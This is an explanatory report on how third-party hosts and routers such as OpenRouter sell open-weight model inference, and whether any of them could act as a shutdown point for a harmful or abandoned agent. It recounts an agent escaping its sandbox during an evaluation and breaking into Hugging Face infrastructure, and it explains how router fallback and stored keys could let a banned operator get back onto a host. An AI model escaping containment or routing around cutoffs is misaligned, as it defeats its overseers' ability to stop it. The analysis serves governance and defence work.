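# Third-party inference providers and model routers for open-weight models

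## How open-weight models are sold as a service, and what could stop an agent that uses one

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training produces. A computer that has them can generate the model's output without further contact with the company that trained it. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi are open-weight families. Anthropic's Claude is a closed model. Its weights stay on machines that Anthropic and its cloud partners control, and customers can use it only over the internet.

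"Open-weight" is a weaker label than "open source". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which included the account of training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. For this section, it matters only that the weights can be downloaded. As of September 2026, Mozilla put downloadable models about four months behind the best closed ones.

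Few people who use the largest open-weight models run them on their own machines. Inference, which means running a trained model to produce output, takes specialised hardware when the model is large. In Mozilla's comparison, the best model that fits on one server scores ten points below the top on an index of model capability, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scores twenty-three below. Self-hosting, which means running the model on owned or rented hardware, also takes engineers. So most customers buy inference from a host (also called an inference provider), a company or network that runs the model on its machines and sells access to it. Hosts charge by the token, a unit of text equal to about three quarters of an English word.

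### One request, from an agent to a host and back

A shop might use an agent to watch its competitors' prices. An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly and acts on the output with tools, such as a browser or a payment account. The program is small and can run on a laptop, but the model that determines its next step, in this example Kimi K2.5, runs on a host's machines elsewhere.

Before the agent can use a model, its operator needs an account with a seller. One kind of seller is a router, a service that takes requests through one account and passes each to one of many hosts. At OpenRouter, the leading router, the operator deposits money as credits and creates an API key, as OpenRouter's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. An API is an interface through which one program requests work from another. The key is a secret string that the agent's program attaches to every request.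 The router charges the account the key belongs to, regardless of who or what sent the request.

The agent's program assembles a prompt from the operator's instructions, a record of the steps so far, the text of the web page it has just fetched, and a list of available tools. The router checks the key and the balance, picks a host and forwards the prompt. If that host returns an error, the router automatically tries another, which is known as fallback. The host runs the model and sends back either text or a tool call, which is a structured instruction such as "open this page". The router relays the reply and deducts the price from the credits. The agent's program opens the page, adds the result to its record and sends the whole record again. A long task can take hundreds of these rounds.

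The rounds are cheap. At invented but plausible prices of $1 per million prompt tokens and $3 per million output tokens, a round with 20,000 prompt tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs 2.3 cents, and five hundred such rounds cost $11.50. Real bills are more complicated. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) lists four kinds of tokens that hosts meter: prompt, output, internal reasoning, and cached tokens, which are repeated stretches of prompt that hosts sell at a steep discount.

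Each party on this path sees a different part of what the agent does. The operator can see everything if it monitors the agent. The router knows the account and how it pays, and every prompt passes through its systems, but it keeps little of the text. OpenRouter stores prompts and replies only if the customer opts in, with exceptions for suspected child sexual abuse material and for certain endpoints that retain text to prevent abuse. It does store metadata, the facts about a request other than its content. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) uses such records and lists their fields as time, model, host, token counts, speed, and whether the request involved tools. It locates customers by the billing location of the account because network addresses were too imprecise.

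The host sees the text of the prompt and the reply, and keeps them for as long as its own retention policy provides. It knows much less about the customer. When a request comes through a router, the host's paying customer is the router. OpenRouter sends a hashed user identity, a scrambled code that stands for the account without naming it, only to hosts that require a user identity. A host that spots abuse can report the request numbers. Under the rules in OpenRouter's *For providers*, the router then matches them to an account and has its own staff review it. The report triggers no automatic enforcement, and the host never learns the account's name.

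Users are also more anonymous when they share an app's account. Unless the app labels each user, they all have the same identity upstream, and OpenRouter's *User Tracking* warns that a host trying to block one user can then block the whole account.

Neither the router nor the host sees the agent act. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to trace agents to their operators, describes the host as observing only what crosses its API boundary. The host sees an instruction to open a page, then a new prompt containing the page's text. If a faulty stopping rule makes the agent fetch the same page from the competitor's website ten thousand times, the competitor sees the requests and a network address, but nothing that shows which model, host or account is behind them. Moonshot, which trained the model, sees nothing unless it is also the host.

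### Developer, host, router and customer

Demirer and colleagues describe the market as a vertical chain. Developers train models, hosts run them, and routers, which Demirer and colleagues call "aggregators", resell access to many hosts through one interface. Customers build products or agents on the models. A company can hold several of these positions at once. Google, for example, both trains and hosts models.

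A dispute in March 2026 identified the companies in most of the chain. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had launched a model called Composer 2 that was then reported to be built on Kimi K2.5. Moonshot confirmed this in a public post, which the blogger Willison (2026) quoted, and added that Cursor accessed Kimi through Fireworks AI under "an authorized commercial partnership". Moonshot was the developer, Fireworks AI the host and Cursor the customer. The word "authorized" suggests that a developer may keep some contractual control over a large, named company that builds on its weights. A contract gives the developer grounds to sue but no way to halt the model on someone else's machine.

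Cursor dealt with its host directly in that arrangement, but smaller customers often go through a router. OpenRouter (2026) reported in August that it was processing more than ten trillion tokens a day from over 400 models, for more than ten million developers and companies. Mozilla counted eight open-weight models among the ten that processed the most tokens there that month. Stripe, which processes card payments, completed its purchase of OpenRouter on 10 November, according to FinWave Japan's *Stripe、AIモデル選択基盤「OpenRouter」の買収を完了、収益とコスト最適化を支援* (2026).

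The developer of a closed model can control access to it even when other companies sell it. Anthropic sells Claude on its own platform and through Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and Demirer and colleagues note that it still controls the terms of access in all of them. If Anthropic decides to cut off a customer or prohibit a whole use of Claude, no other seller can supply it. Anthropic can also retire a model everywhere. The developer of an open-weight model gives up this power when it releases the weights. OpenAI, which also sells closed models, published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a permissive licence in August 2025. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the US government can run these in classified facilities cut off from the internet, with no relationship to OpenAI and no usage policy to negotiate. Anyone else with the hardware can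 also run them independently of OpenAI. Even if OpenAI deleted its own copy, every host that had already downloaded the weights could go on selling access to the models.

### Why an agent's supply of inference matters

An agent needs a new reply from the model for every round of inference, and without one it cannot read the next page or choose the next step. Whoever supplies the replies might therefore be able to stop the agent, which would matter most when its operator will not or cannot.

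Sometimes an agent is left without an operator, such as when a company folds or an engineer changes jobs and leaves it running on a forgotten server. The agent won't necessarily run out of credit, because OpenRouter lets customers set their balance to refill automatically when it drops below a threshold, so it can keep running as long as the payment card works.

Other operators intend the harm their agents cause. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a romance-scam agent that talks to hundreds of victims at once, each of whom sees only the fake romantic partner. They also cite an espionage campaign in which a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly thirty targets. They observe that skilled attackers also rely on hosted models, because those are the easiest way to get the strongest capabilities.

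In July 2026 Hugging Face, the company whose site distributes most open-weight models, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into part of its infrastructure. The agent was acting against the wishes of its operator, OpenAI. It had escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, during an evaluation that OpenAI was running. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed something odd in its evaluation. Nothing in the attack traffic pointed to OpenAI, so nobody knew whose agent it was until the two companies connected their investigations. The agent ran on OpenAI's own internal model, so OpenAI was its developer, host and operator, and could shut it down once it knew. An agent on an open-weight model might have a different company in each of those roles, or a host that has never heard of the operator.

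### Three tests of a shutdown point

A shutdown point is a party that can stop an agent by detecting it and withdrawing something the agent needs and cannot quickly replace.

A host may process every word an agent reads and still have no reason to connect that traffic with the flood of requests the agent is sending to a website in another country. Chocron and colleagues use the term attribution for matching an agent's observed behaviour to the account that pays for its model calls. When the host sits behind a router, attribution also depends on the router's records.

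The test that sellers pass most easily is whether they can refuse service. A host can throttle, suspend or close an account, and a router can do the same to its own customers. The developer of an open-weight model cannot, unless it also hosts the model. A cutoff is a decision by one or more hosts or routers to stop serving an account, a payer or a whole model.

Whether lost access could be replaced in time is harder to judge, because it depends on who would replace it and how quickly the harm happens. A scammer who loses one account can open another by hand. An abandoned agent has nobody to do that for it, though a router's fallback may move it to a new host before anyone notices that the first one refused it. An agent that has escaped its operator's control would have to find a new account and a way to pay for it. Losing inference for an hour would hardly affect a scam that runs for months,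 but during a break-in it could give the defenders time to lock the intruder out. Even closed developers are imperfect shutdown points, since an agent that loses access to Claude may work well enough on Kimi.

After the Hugging Face attack, the defenders quickly replaced models that refused to help them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes how the response team tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker events with leading models behind commercial APIs. The models refused because the material contained real attack commands, so the team finished the job on GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it ran itself. The obstacle was the models' built-in caution rather than a closed account, and Hugging Face has machines and expertise that few operators can match. Still, the refusals, by models from some of the best-resourced sellers in the industry, only made the team switch models.

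### Two opposing answers

People who study AI governance disagree about whether this trade contains any shutdown points, and most of the disagreement is over replacement.

One answer is that the company hosting the model can refuse to serve the agent. Anyone can download a large open-weight model, but few can run it well, so an operator who has escaped the developer's control still ends up needing an account with a host. Chocron and colleagues call a hosted API the default way to deploy a capable agent, for malicious operators as well as careless ones. The wider argument comes from work on the computing power used to train models. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) traces it to Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, who proposed that the US government require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, and to later work by Heim and colleagues, who saw those companies as record-keepers and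 enforcers for regulators. Ansari thinks the argument also applies to inference, where the same kind of company plays the same role. Volume makes this harder in practice, because a training run has one large customer who commits for weeks, while inference consists of many small requests sent by programs. On this view, hosts already have the power to refuse service, and handling the volume is a problem of engineering and law.

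The other answer is that one host's refusal would not stop an agent, because many other hosts sell the same model. Every host of Kimi K2.5 runs the same weights, so a customer loses very little by switching, and Demirer and colleagues found that some models had more than twenty hosts by late 2025. Routers make switching even easier, which is what customers pay them for. A strict host would therefore mostly lose business to a lax one. Ansari cites a researcher named Alexander for the broader claim that capable open-weight models make control through chokepoints partly obsolete, because their deployment does not pass through a small number of clouds. Rules aimed at the big cloud companies would not cover models hosted elsewhere. Even if every host refused at once, an operator with enough money could rent the hardware and run the weights itself.

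## How a router chooses a host and what it can refuse

An agent can easily replace one host with another largely because a router makes the switch. OpenRouter publishes its routing rules in some detail, so readers can follow what happens when a host or the router itself refuses a request.

### From one account to one host

An OpenRouter customer has one account and one balance of credits, which work with all the hosts and models OpenRouter offers. In September 2026 it advertised more than 80 hosts and 500 models. The customer needs no contract, key or payment card at any of the hosts.

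When a request arrives, the router first discards the hosts that are not allowed to serve it. The customer controls most of these filters. OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* describes a maximum price, lists of allowed and excluded hosts, and a setting that skips hosts that collect user data. A stricter setting requires zero data retention, which is a host's promise not to store prompts and outputs after serving a request. If no host meets the price limit, the request fails, whereas a preference for speed only moves slow hosts to the end of the queue. The data filters are off by default, and OpenRouter warns that its labels for hosts' data policies reflect its best knowledge and are not definitive. Agent programs can have the same controls built in. Nous Research's *Provider routing*, the instructions for its Hermes Agent, describes a settings file where users can rank hosts, with unlisted hosts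 as fallbacks.

The router then chooses among the remaining hosts. As late as June 2026, OpenRouter described a default that weighted each stable host by the inverse square of its price. The router was nine times as likely to try a host charging $1 per million tokens first as one charging $3. The current default uses measurements of recent traffic to estimate the actual cost of a good response at each host. These measurements cover the price after cache discounts, the speed, the delay before the first token, how often the host is full or fails, and whether its tool calls are well formed. Hosts close to the best share most of the traffic, and the router picks one of them at random in proportion to its share. Later requests in the same conversation stay with that host while it keeps the earlier text in its cache.

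If the request fails, the router picks again in the same way from the remaining hosts. This rule covers failed requests in general, so the router probably treats a host that rejects a customer with an error message much like one that has crashed. But when a model writes that it cannot help, the host has served the request successfully, and the router passes the text on.

A request can also name several models. By default, the router tries the hosts of the first model before those of the second, so an agent could continue on a different model even if every host of its usual model refused the request.

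Customers can turn fallback off or restrict a request to one host. OpenRouter cautions that narrowing the list of hosts limits its ability to recover when a request fails. An operator who wanted a dependable way to stop an agent might deliberately restrict its requests to one host, because a refusal by that host would then stop the agent.

The bill is the host's price plus a platform fee of about 5% to 5.5%, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter pivoting to brokerage economics*. On the $11.50 task priced in the previous section, the fee would be about 60 cents. OpenRouter therefore loses little revenue when it closes a single account, and the host loses more because it receives the rest of the bill.

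The routing formula may also penalise strict hosts. A host whose errors are far worse than its competitors' gets no traffic until it recovers. If refusals on policy grounds count as errors, a host that screens its customers carefully could lose ordinary traffic as well as abusive traffic.

### Customers who bring their own keys

Some customers already have an account with a host and use the router only for convenience. OpenRouter lets them store their key for that host, an arrangement called "bring your own key", or BYOK. Requests sent with that key run through the customer's account, under the limits and prices agreed with the host.

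OpenRouter's *BYOK* explains that the router tries the customer's keys first by default. If they all hit a rate limit or fail, it uses shared capacity, meaning OpenRouter's own accounts with the hosts, unless the customer has turned this off for a given host. For example, a customer with keys for Amazon, Google and Anthropic gets up to six attempts at a request, three with the customer's keys and then three at the same companies through OpenRouter's accounts.

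The default could let an operator back onto a host that has closed its account for abuse and revoked its key. OpenRouter lists a revoked key among the errors that customers may see, and such an error seems to be enough to trigger the fallback. The operator's requests could then reach the host again a second later as part of OpenRouter's traffic, without the operator's name.

Whether a host learns who the end customer is depends on whose key the request carries. With the customer's own key, the host knows whatever it collected when the customer signed up. On shared capacity, it receives at most the hashed identity described in the previous section. If an app labels its users, OpenRouter includes each label in the hash and never forwards the original, so the host still cannot tell who the user is. Companies can also register their users with OpenRouter and later mark one as deactivated, but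 this only changes a record and does not stop the user's requests.

OpenRouter has a better view of refusals than any host because it sees the status code returned by every host it tries for a request, and it shows these codes to the customer. If five hosts rejected the same account within an hour, each would know only about its own decision, while OpenRouter would have all five codes. The codes don't always show why a host refused, however. A "forbidden" response can mean that the host has banned the customer, or only that an Amazon permission wasn't enabled.

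### One refusal among twenty hosts

Suppose that twenty hosts serve one model, and a scam agent reaches all of them through a single router account. If one host recognises the scam and refuses, the router retries with one of the other nineteen, and the operator may never notice. If ten hosts refused, and the router tried all twenty in random order, it would find a willing host after 1.9 attempts on average, and the agent would run slightly slower.

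If the router closes the account instead, the agent loses access to all twenty hosts at once. Its key stops working, and so does the fallback, which is part of the router's service.

If the operator also has direct accounts with three of the hosts, those accounts keep working after the router refuses service. This is true even if the operator had stored the accounts' keys with the router, because only the host that issued a key can revoke it. The agent's program must then send its requests to the hosts' own addresses. An attentive operator can make that change in a few minutes, and no change is needed if the program is already set up to do it. Stopping this agent therefore requires the router and all three hosts to refuse.

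To illustrate how much these cases differ, we can assume that each company has a 90% chance of spotting the agent and refusing it, independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Refusals needed to stop the agent | Chance that all of them happen |
|---|---|---|
| The router stays neutral and each host decides for itself | 20 | 12% |
| The router decides, and the customer has no other account | 1 | 90% |
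| The router decides, and the customer has direct accounts with three hosts | 4 | 66% |

The independence assumption is unrealistic because hosts that used the same detection software would tend to catch the same agents. That would raise the first figure to at most 90%. It is also generous to assume that a router detects abuse as well as a host does, since OpenRouter keeps little of the text and learns of much abuse only when a host reports it.

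People who call routers a source of redundancy and people who call them a point of control are both right about the product, but they expect its owner to act differently. If the router never refuses anyone, a refusal by one host has almost no effect, whereas if it acts on its hosts' reports, one host's discovery can lead to a cutoff at all twenty.

The effect of closing an account also depends on who, if anyone, is operating the agent. If the router closes an abandoned agent's only account, the agent stops for good, whereas a fallback would have kept it running through nineteen refusals. A professional scammer may have spare accounts ready, so closing one may not stop them.

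### OpenRouter, Stripe and Hugging Face

The router's own decision has become more important during 2026, because more traffic now passes through one company's system.

OpenRouter is a New York company that Alex Atallah started in 2023 after leaving OpenSea, a digital collectibles marketplace he had co-founded. It had about 90 employees in August 2026. On 19 August, Stripe and OpenRouter confirmed that Stripe had agreed to buy the company, but they didn't name a price. Fortune's *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter* (2026) carried a Bloomberg report of a price above $7 billion. Investors had reportedly valued the company at $1.3 billion only months earlier. Dina (2026), in *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter, reportedly $7.5bn+*, cites $7.5 billion from the New York Times and more than $8 billion from Axios. Stripe (2026) announced in November that the deal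 had closed.

OpenRouter wrote that it was selling partly because there is "no one better at managing fraud and abuse" than Stripe, and because it expects the problem to get harder for AI companies. It did not say what kind of abuse it meant, but since it sells prepaid credits, it may well have meant mostly stolen cards and fake accounts. Tools that detect a fraudster returning under a new name could also detect a banned agent operator doing the same, but someone would first have to decide to ban the operator.

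Nothing else in the announcement suggests a stricter router. OpenRouter promised to keep its product and roadmap unchanged and to base its routing decisions only on the user's interest. Stripe's stated plans are also commercial. FinWave Japan reports that Stripe wants to combine its billing with OpenRouter's choice of models so that businesses can compare a task's revenue with its inference cost.

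On 16 November, six days after the sale closed, Hugging Face replaced its own router for language models with OpenRouter's, as Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues (2026) announced in *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces*. The router serves Inference Providers, which lets people call hosted models with a Hugging Face account. According to Hugging Face's *Inference Providers documentation*, the old router took the first available host from a list ranked by the user. The new one picks a host by live price, speed and reliability, and retries at another if the first fails. By OpenRouter's measurements, which the Japanese news site Labomaru (らぼまる) quotes in *Hugging Face、OpenRouterと連携 オープンウェイト運用強化* (2026), the change reduced capacity errors by 46%. Users can still choose a host or turn hosts off.

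Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that hosts run on, agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion, as Parekh reported in *AI* (2026).

The switch gives OpenRouter more control over whole models than over individual customers. If it stopped routing requests to a particular model, customers of both OpenRouter and Inference Providers would presumably lose access through those services on the same day. But users of Inference Providers still sign in with a Hugging Face token, so someone banned by OpenRouter could perhaps return through Hugging Face. To prevent this, the two companies would have to match accounts, and neither announced any such matching.

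### Rival gateways and routing software

Customers who leave OpenRouter can use competing products, often called gateways. Sacra's *Model Routing Becomes AI Operating System* lists Vercel, Databricks and Kong among the companies that offer them. Ramp, better known for corporate payment cards, has one too. According to Ramp's *Bring your own key*, customers can add keys for OpenAI, Fireworks and xAI, and a fallback to Ramp's shared key is on by default, much as at OpenRouter. The startup TrustedRouter closed its first funding round in October, and Capelouto (2026), in *OpenRouter challenger closes seed round*, describes it as one of a growing number of such firms.

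OpenRouter's size may not protect it from rival routers for long. Albergotti (2026) argues in *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion* that routing could become a commodity, with every router finding the cheapest model that is good enough. He adds that Stripe can afford this because it cares more about the customer relationship than about the margin on each call. If routing does become a commodity, it will be easy to buy from another company. In the twenty-host example, an account with a second router would restore all twenty hosts, while three direct accounts would restore only three. The next section covers each router's market share.

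Small operators can enter this business because much of the software is free. PrivateRouter, a little-known router service, lists LiteLLM spend logs among the data it stores, so it appears to be built at least partly on LiteLLM, an open-source routing program. Any customer can also run this kind of software privately. *Provider routing / fallback*, the documentation of one programming library, describes a function that tries a list of models from different companies in order until one responds. It moves to the next model after a rate limit, a server error or the withdrawal of a model.

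When customers run private routing software, no routing company can refuse them. But the software needs a valid key for every host on its list, so the customer must open an account with each host, pay it and accept whatever checks it makes. A routing company's customer can be unknown to all the hosts, while someone who runs the software themselves is a direct customer of every host they use. Each host can therefore close that person's account without asking a router who is behind it.

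### Whether hosts of the same model are interchangeable

The description so far leaves out differences in quality between hosts. The weights are in principle identical, but each host runs them with its own software, so the results differ more than customers might expect.

OpenRouter tests the hosts itself. Mo Moustafa, a developer whose AI assistant, Olly, has handled about six million messages on open-weight models through OpenRouter, collected the scores for one version of DeepSeek V4 Flash on 7 September 2026. *So you want to use OpenRouter?* (Moustafa, 2026) reports scores on two benchmarks, averaged over 32 days. GPQA Diamond consists of difficult science questions. TAU-Bench Airline requires the model to use tools and deal with a simulated airline customer, which is closer to an agent's work.

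DeepSeek, which trained the model and also hosts it, scored 81.3% on the airline test. DigitalOcean scored 58.4% with the same weights. An agent forced to switch from DeepSeek to DigitalOcean would fail about 42 tasks in a hundred instead of 19, which could ruin a long job in which each step depends on the previous one.

The 23-point gap is between the hosts at the two ends of the list. Of the 32 hosts on the board, 29 scored between 70% and 78%, with a median of about 75%, so landing on the worst one would be unlucky. Moving from DeepSeek to a typical host would raise the number of failures from 19 to 25 in a hundred, and moving between two typical hosts would make almost no difference.

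A host that does badly in one test can do well in another. In July, Moustafa found that Fireworks scored 46% on the airline test, 30 points behind. On another open-weight model, GLM 5.3 Flash, DigitalOcean scored 73.3%, in line with the other hosts, and had one of the best results on the science questions. A sensible customer would have to check hosts again for each model, as would anyone trying to predict where a displaced agent will end up and how well it will work there.

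Moustafa filtered hosts by their declared precision for a month and concluded that it predicted little, although quantization (storing the weights at lower precision to save memory) is an obvious possible cause of poor results. Hosts that use four bits per number scored in the middle of those that use eight. Much of the trouble he describes comes from the software around the model. Some hosts fail to recognise a tool call and return it as ordinary text, so the agent's program has nothing to execute. Some ignore the setting for how long the model should reason. In a very small test, with three small images, DeepInfra's copy of a Qwen model read a K as an R and called a red square blue, while four other hosts got everything right.

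Faults like these are worse for an agent than a plain refusal, because they arrive as successful replies. The router treats the request as served and does not retry it. An agent that depends on images could move to a host that cannot read them and carry on with invented descriptions. Moustafa's remedy is to have his program treat an empty reply as a failure and ask again. An abandoned agent will do this only if its programmer included that check.

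The other costs of changing hosts are small. A new host can take over in the middle of a job because every request contains the agent's whole record. The new host won't have that record in its cache, so the agent pays full price for one round. At the $1 per million prompt tokens assumed earlier, and assuming cached text costs a tenth as much, a 20,000-token prompt costs 2 cents instead of 0.2. An agent expelled by twenty hosts in a row would spend about 36 cents more.

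## How concentrated the hosting of open-weight models is

An agent can switch hosts easily, but only if another host offers the same model and has machines free to run it. Market shares, the usual measure of concentration, don't measure either condition.

The number of hosts that offer a model determines whether a customer refused by one can switch to another. If one host handles 90% of a model's traffic and nineteen small hosts handle the rest, a scammer whose account the large host closes can still try the other nineteen. A host with 1% of all traffic can disrupt the scam more if it is the only one that offers the model the scam depends on. Spare capacity determines whether the remaining hosts can take many refused customers at once. Traffic share matters mainly for detection, because a host that processes a sixth of all requests has more chances to notice a harmful agent than one that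 processes a thousandth.

### Shares of traffic on OpenRouter

Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) gives the most detailed public figures on hosts. According to Vantage's *Methodology*, the figures come from the token counts on each host's OpenRouter page. On 27 November 2026, OpenRouter handled about 37 trillion tokens. DeepSeek and Tencent, both Chinese developers that host their own models, had the largest shares.

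The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all sellers. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Four equal sellers score 4 × 25², or 2,500, and a hundred equal sellers score 100.

| Host | Share of tokens, 27 November | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 16.7% | 279 |
| Tencent | 12.5% | 156 |
| DeepInfra | 7.8% | 61 |
| Wafer | 5.3% | 28 |
| OpenAI | 4.9% | 24 |
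| The next ten hosts | 20.9% in total | 48 |
| Fifteen largest hosts | 68.1% | 596 |

The hosts outside the top fifteen had 31.9% between them. Each had at most 1.7%, the share of the fifteenth, so together they add at most 54 points to the index. That puts it between 596 and 650, roughly the score of sixteen equal hosts. Under the merger guidelines that the US antitrust agencies issued in 2023, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800, and the agencies generally call it moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800.

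This calculation includes closed models. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) puts open-weight models at 78% of tokens in the week of 23 November. Three of the fifteen largest hosts sell mainly closed models: OpenAI, Anthropic's platform on Amazon's cloud, and a host that Vantage doesn't name, probably Google. Excluding these three and dividing the other shares by 0.78 gives an index of about 910. Counting the smaller hosts could raise it to 970 at most. Open-weight hosting is therefore more concentrated than the router's traffic as a whole, but still just below the moderate range.

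Four hosts (DeepSeek, Tencent, DeepInfra and Wafer) carried just over half of the traffic the router sent to open-weight models. If those four looked for harmful agents, they could examine that share of the traffic, but they could not keep the agents they found from moving elsewhere.

Open-weight models had a much smaller share a year earlier. OpenRouter puts it at 31% in the week of 1 December 2025, and Aubakirova and colleagues described roughly 30% as an equilibrium that month. Agent use also grew as their share rose. API keys that behave like agents, judging by signs such as frequent tool calls and short gaps between requests, sent 79% of all tokens in November 2026. Customers still spend nearly three-quarters of their money on closed models.

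Vercel, which runs a rival gateway, has seen a similar change. Its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 11% of its tokens in April and 36% in July, but accounted for only 8.6% of July's spending. Those shares count only four developers, all of which serve their own models. Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) reports that the share had reached 56% by August. Most tokens on both gateways now go to open-weight models, which their developers cannot withdraw.

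### How quickly the shares change

The same calculation would have given a very different result a week before the November snapshot. Tencent's share fell by 34.1 percentage points in those seven days, so it must have started at 46.6%. The square of that share alone is about 2,170, which is well into the highly concentrated range.

However, the earlier reading may be wrong. It implies that Tencent served about 24 trillion tokens in a single day, but OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* lists 56.6 trillion tokens over the thirty days to 7 December for Hy4 flash, Tencent's most popular model there. Either Tencent was also hosting other developers' models on a very large scale, or the count is wrong.

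Other swings are more plausible. Hy4 flash lost 65% of its traffic in the week to 7 December. In early September, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 dropped from 9.14 trillion tokens a week to 2.35 trillion, according to *周Token消耗榜丨智谱、DeepSeek、腾讯“近身肉搏”，韩国首现上榜选手* on the Chinese technology site DoNews. Wafer's traffic grew about 65-fold, from 29 billion tokens a day in late August to 1.88 trillion in November, when it was the fourth-largest host. InferenceNet went from no recorded traffic to ninth place over the same three months.

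Free offers explain some of this. Developers sometimes test unreleased models on OpenRouter anonymously and without charge. One such model, Ox Alpha, topped the weekly ranking until Z.ai confirmed that it was GLM-5.3-Flash and the free test ended. It then disappeared from the list. Vantage's figures for 26 August group anonymous models under "Stealth", which has 4 trillion tokens, or 22% of the day's total. Stealth contributes 470 points to that day's index of about 820. Recalculated without Stealth, the index is about 570.

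In all, 28% of that day's tokens were free. Some paid tokens are nearly free too. In November, Tencent had an eighth of the traffic but too little revenue to make Vantage's list of the fifteen highest earners, so it charged less than about 5.4 cents per million tokens. A promotion can make a host look dominant for a few weeks even if few of its customers depend on it.

OpenRouter's rules also affect the shares. After its recent change of default, a host could gain or lose traffic without any customer choosing to switch hosts.

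### How many hosts offer the same model

The best evidence on how concentrated hosting is comes from Demirer and colleagues, who compiled a history of the market from OpenRouter's public pages, partly through the Internet Archive. They checked many of their findings against records of how companies used models on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Their OpenRouter data begin in July 2023, but prices and token counts for individual hosts start only in April 2025, and the token counts cover only each model's ten busiest hosts.

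One count of hosts rose from 27 in November 2024 to 48 by April 2025 and 90 by December. These totals are cumulative, so they include any hosts that had since left. OpenRouter's own count rose from 78 to 131 over the following year. Neither total is a good guide to how many alternatives a refused customer has. Of the 103 hosts on Vantage's August list, one is called FakeProvider, 21 had no recorded traffic, and several generate only images or speech.

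The number of hosts per model varies widely. In the thirty days to 6 December 2025, Demirer and colleagues found 137 open-weight models with a single host and 32 with two. Only 14 had ten or more, and a few of those had over twenty. No closed model had more than five hosts.

So the standard argument that open-weight models have many interchangeable sellers was true of only a small group of models. Those are probably the models that matter most, because hosts have the strongest reason to offer the models customers use most. OpenRouter's quality tests in September 2026 covered 32 hosts for one version of DeepSeek V4 Flash. The successor to that model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, averaged about 15 trillion tokens a day in the last week of November. DeepSeek's own machines served about 6 trillion tokens across all its models on November 27, so other hosts must have been running well over half of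 V4.1 Flash 1017's traffic.

A newly released model can have very few hosts at first. DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨新模型集体亮相，匿名“面包块”引新一轮猜谜* reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October but did not publish its weights until 4 November. For those eleven days, Moonshot had the same control over the model as the developer of a closed model has. A customer it refused during that time would have had to use a different model, though a router can switch between models as well as hosts.

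Customers do not necessarily move freely between hosts, even when they have many to choose from. Demirer and colleagues used 32,539 daily observations to estimate the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in tokens sold when a price rises by 1%. They compared hosts of the same open-weight model on the same day, controlling for each host's usual popularity for that model, its speed, its delay before the first token and the longest prompt it accepts. The estimate was −1.11, so a host that raised its price by 10% would lose about 10% of its tokens.

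That is a small loss for a company whose competitors sell the same weights. Under the router's old inverse-square default alone, a small host would lose about 17%. If that default applied throughout 2025, many customers must have picked a host themselves and stayed with it. Demirer and colleagues add that some of the sensitivity they measured may reflect the router's choices rather than the customers'. They also could not fully rule out that demand also affects price.

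The low elasticity is weaker evidence about the effects of a cutoff than it seems, because it measures how many customers leave when they could stay and pay slightly more. A customer whose account is closed cannot stay, and may not have to choose the next provider if fallback is turned on.

The hosts' technical limits could be a bigger obstacle. Demirer and colleagues found that about 44% of hosts offered identical context windows (the longest text a model can take in at once) for a given model. An agent whose record has grown very long needs a host that accepts all of it. Speed varies more, with 14% of hosts over five times as fast as the slowest host of the same model. An agent moved to a slow host would still work but might miss a deadline.

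### Spare capacity

A single agent needs so little inference that capacity will almost never stop it from moving. In October, the average agent request on OpenRouter contained 86,200 tokens, and the average agent conversation lasted 112 turns. If each turn is one request, a conversation uses roughly ten million tokens. OpenRouter handles several million times that in a day.

Capacity starts to matter when many customers switch hosts at once. A hundred thousand jobs a day, at about ten million tokens each, would take about a trillion tokens, slightly more than Nvidia was serving through OpenRouter in late November. If DeepSeek stopped serving, the other hosts would have to process about 20% more tokens, and only those with its models already loaded could take on its traffic immediately.

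They could probably manage that within weeks. OpenRouter's traffic grew 37% in two weeks, from 182 trillion tokens in the week of 9 November to 250 trillion in the week of 23 November. Individual hosts can expand faster. TechNode's *Tencent expands Hy4 inference capacity tenfold as WorkBuddy demand surges* (2026) reports that Tencent said on 5 November it had increased its capacity for Hy4 tenfold after heavy demand through WorkBuddy, one of its own products. But Tencent has a large cloud business to draw machines from, and a small host would have to find them elsewhere.

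None of this directly measures idle machines, and hosts have little reason to publish that data. Demirer and colleagues found weak evidence that hosts run short of hardware. In their preferred estimate, busier hosts were slightly slower, as they would be if customers were competing for limited machines, but the effect was too small to distinguish reliably from zero.

Fewer hosts can take over a very large model when others drop it. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and, according to DoNews, needs data-centre hardware to run. Even at four bits per parameter, the weights alone take up 1.4 terabytes of memory. If a few large hosts dropped the model at the same time, its users might face queues and errors for days. Users of a small model would be less likely to notice if the same hosts dropped it.

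### Traffic that OpenRouter does not handle

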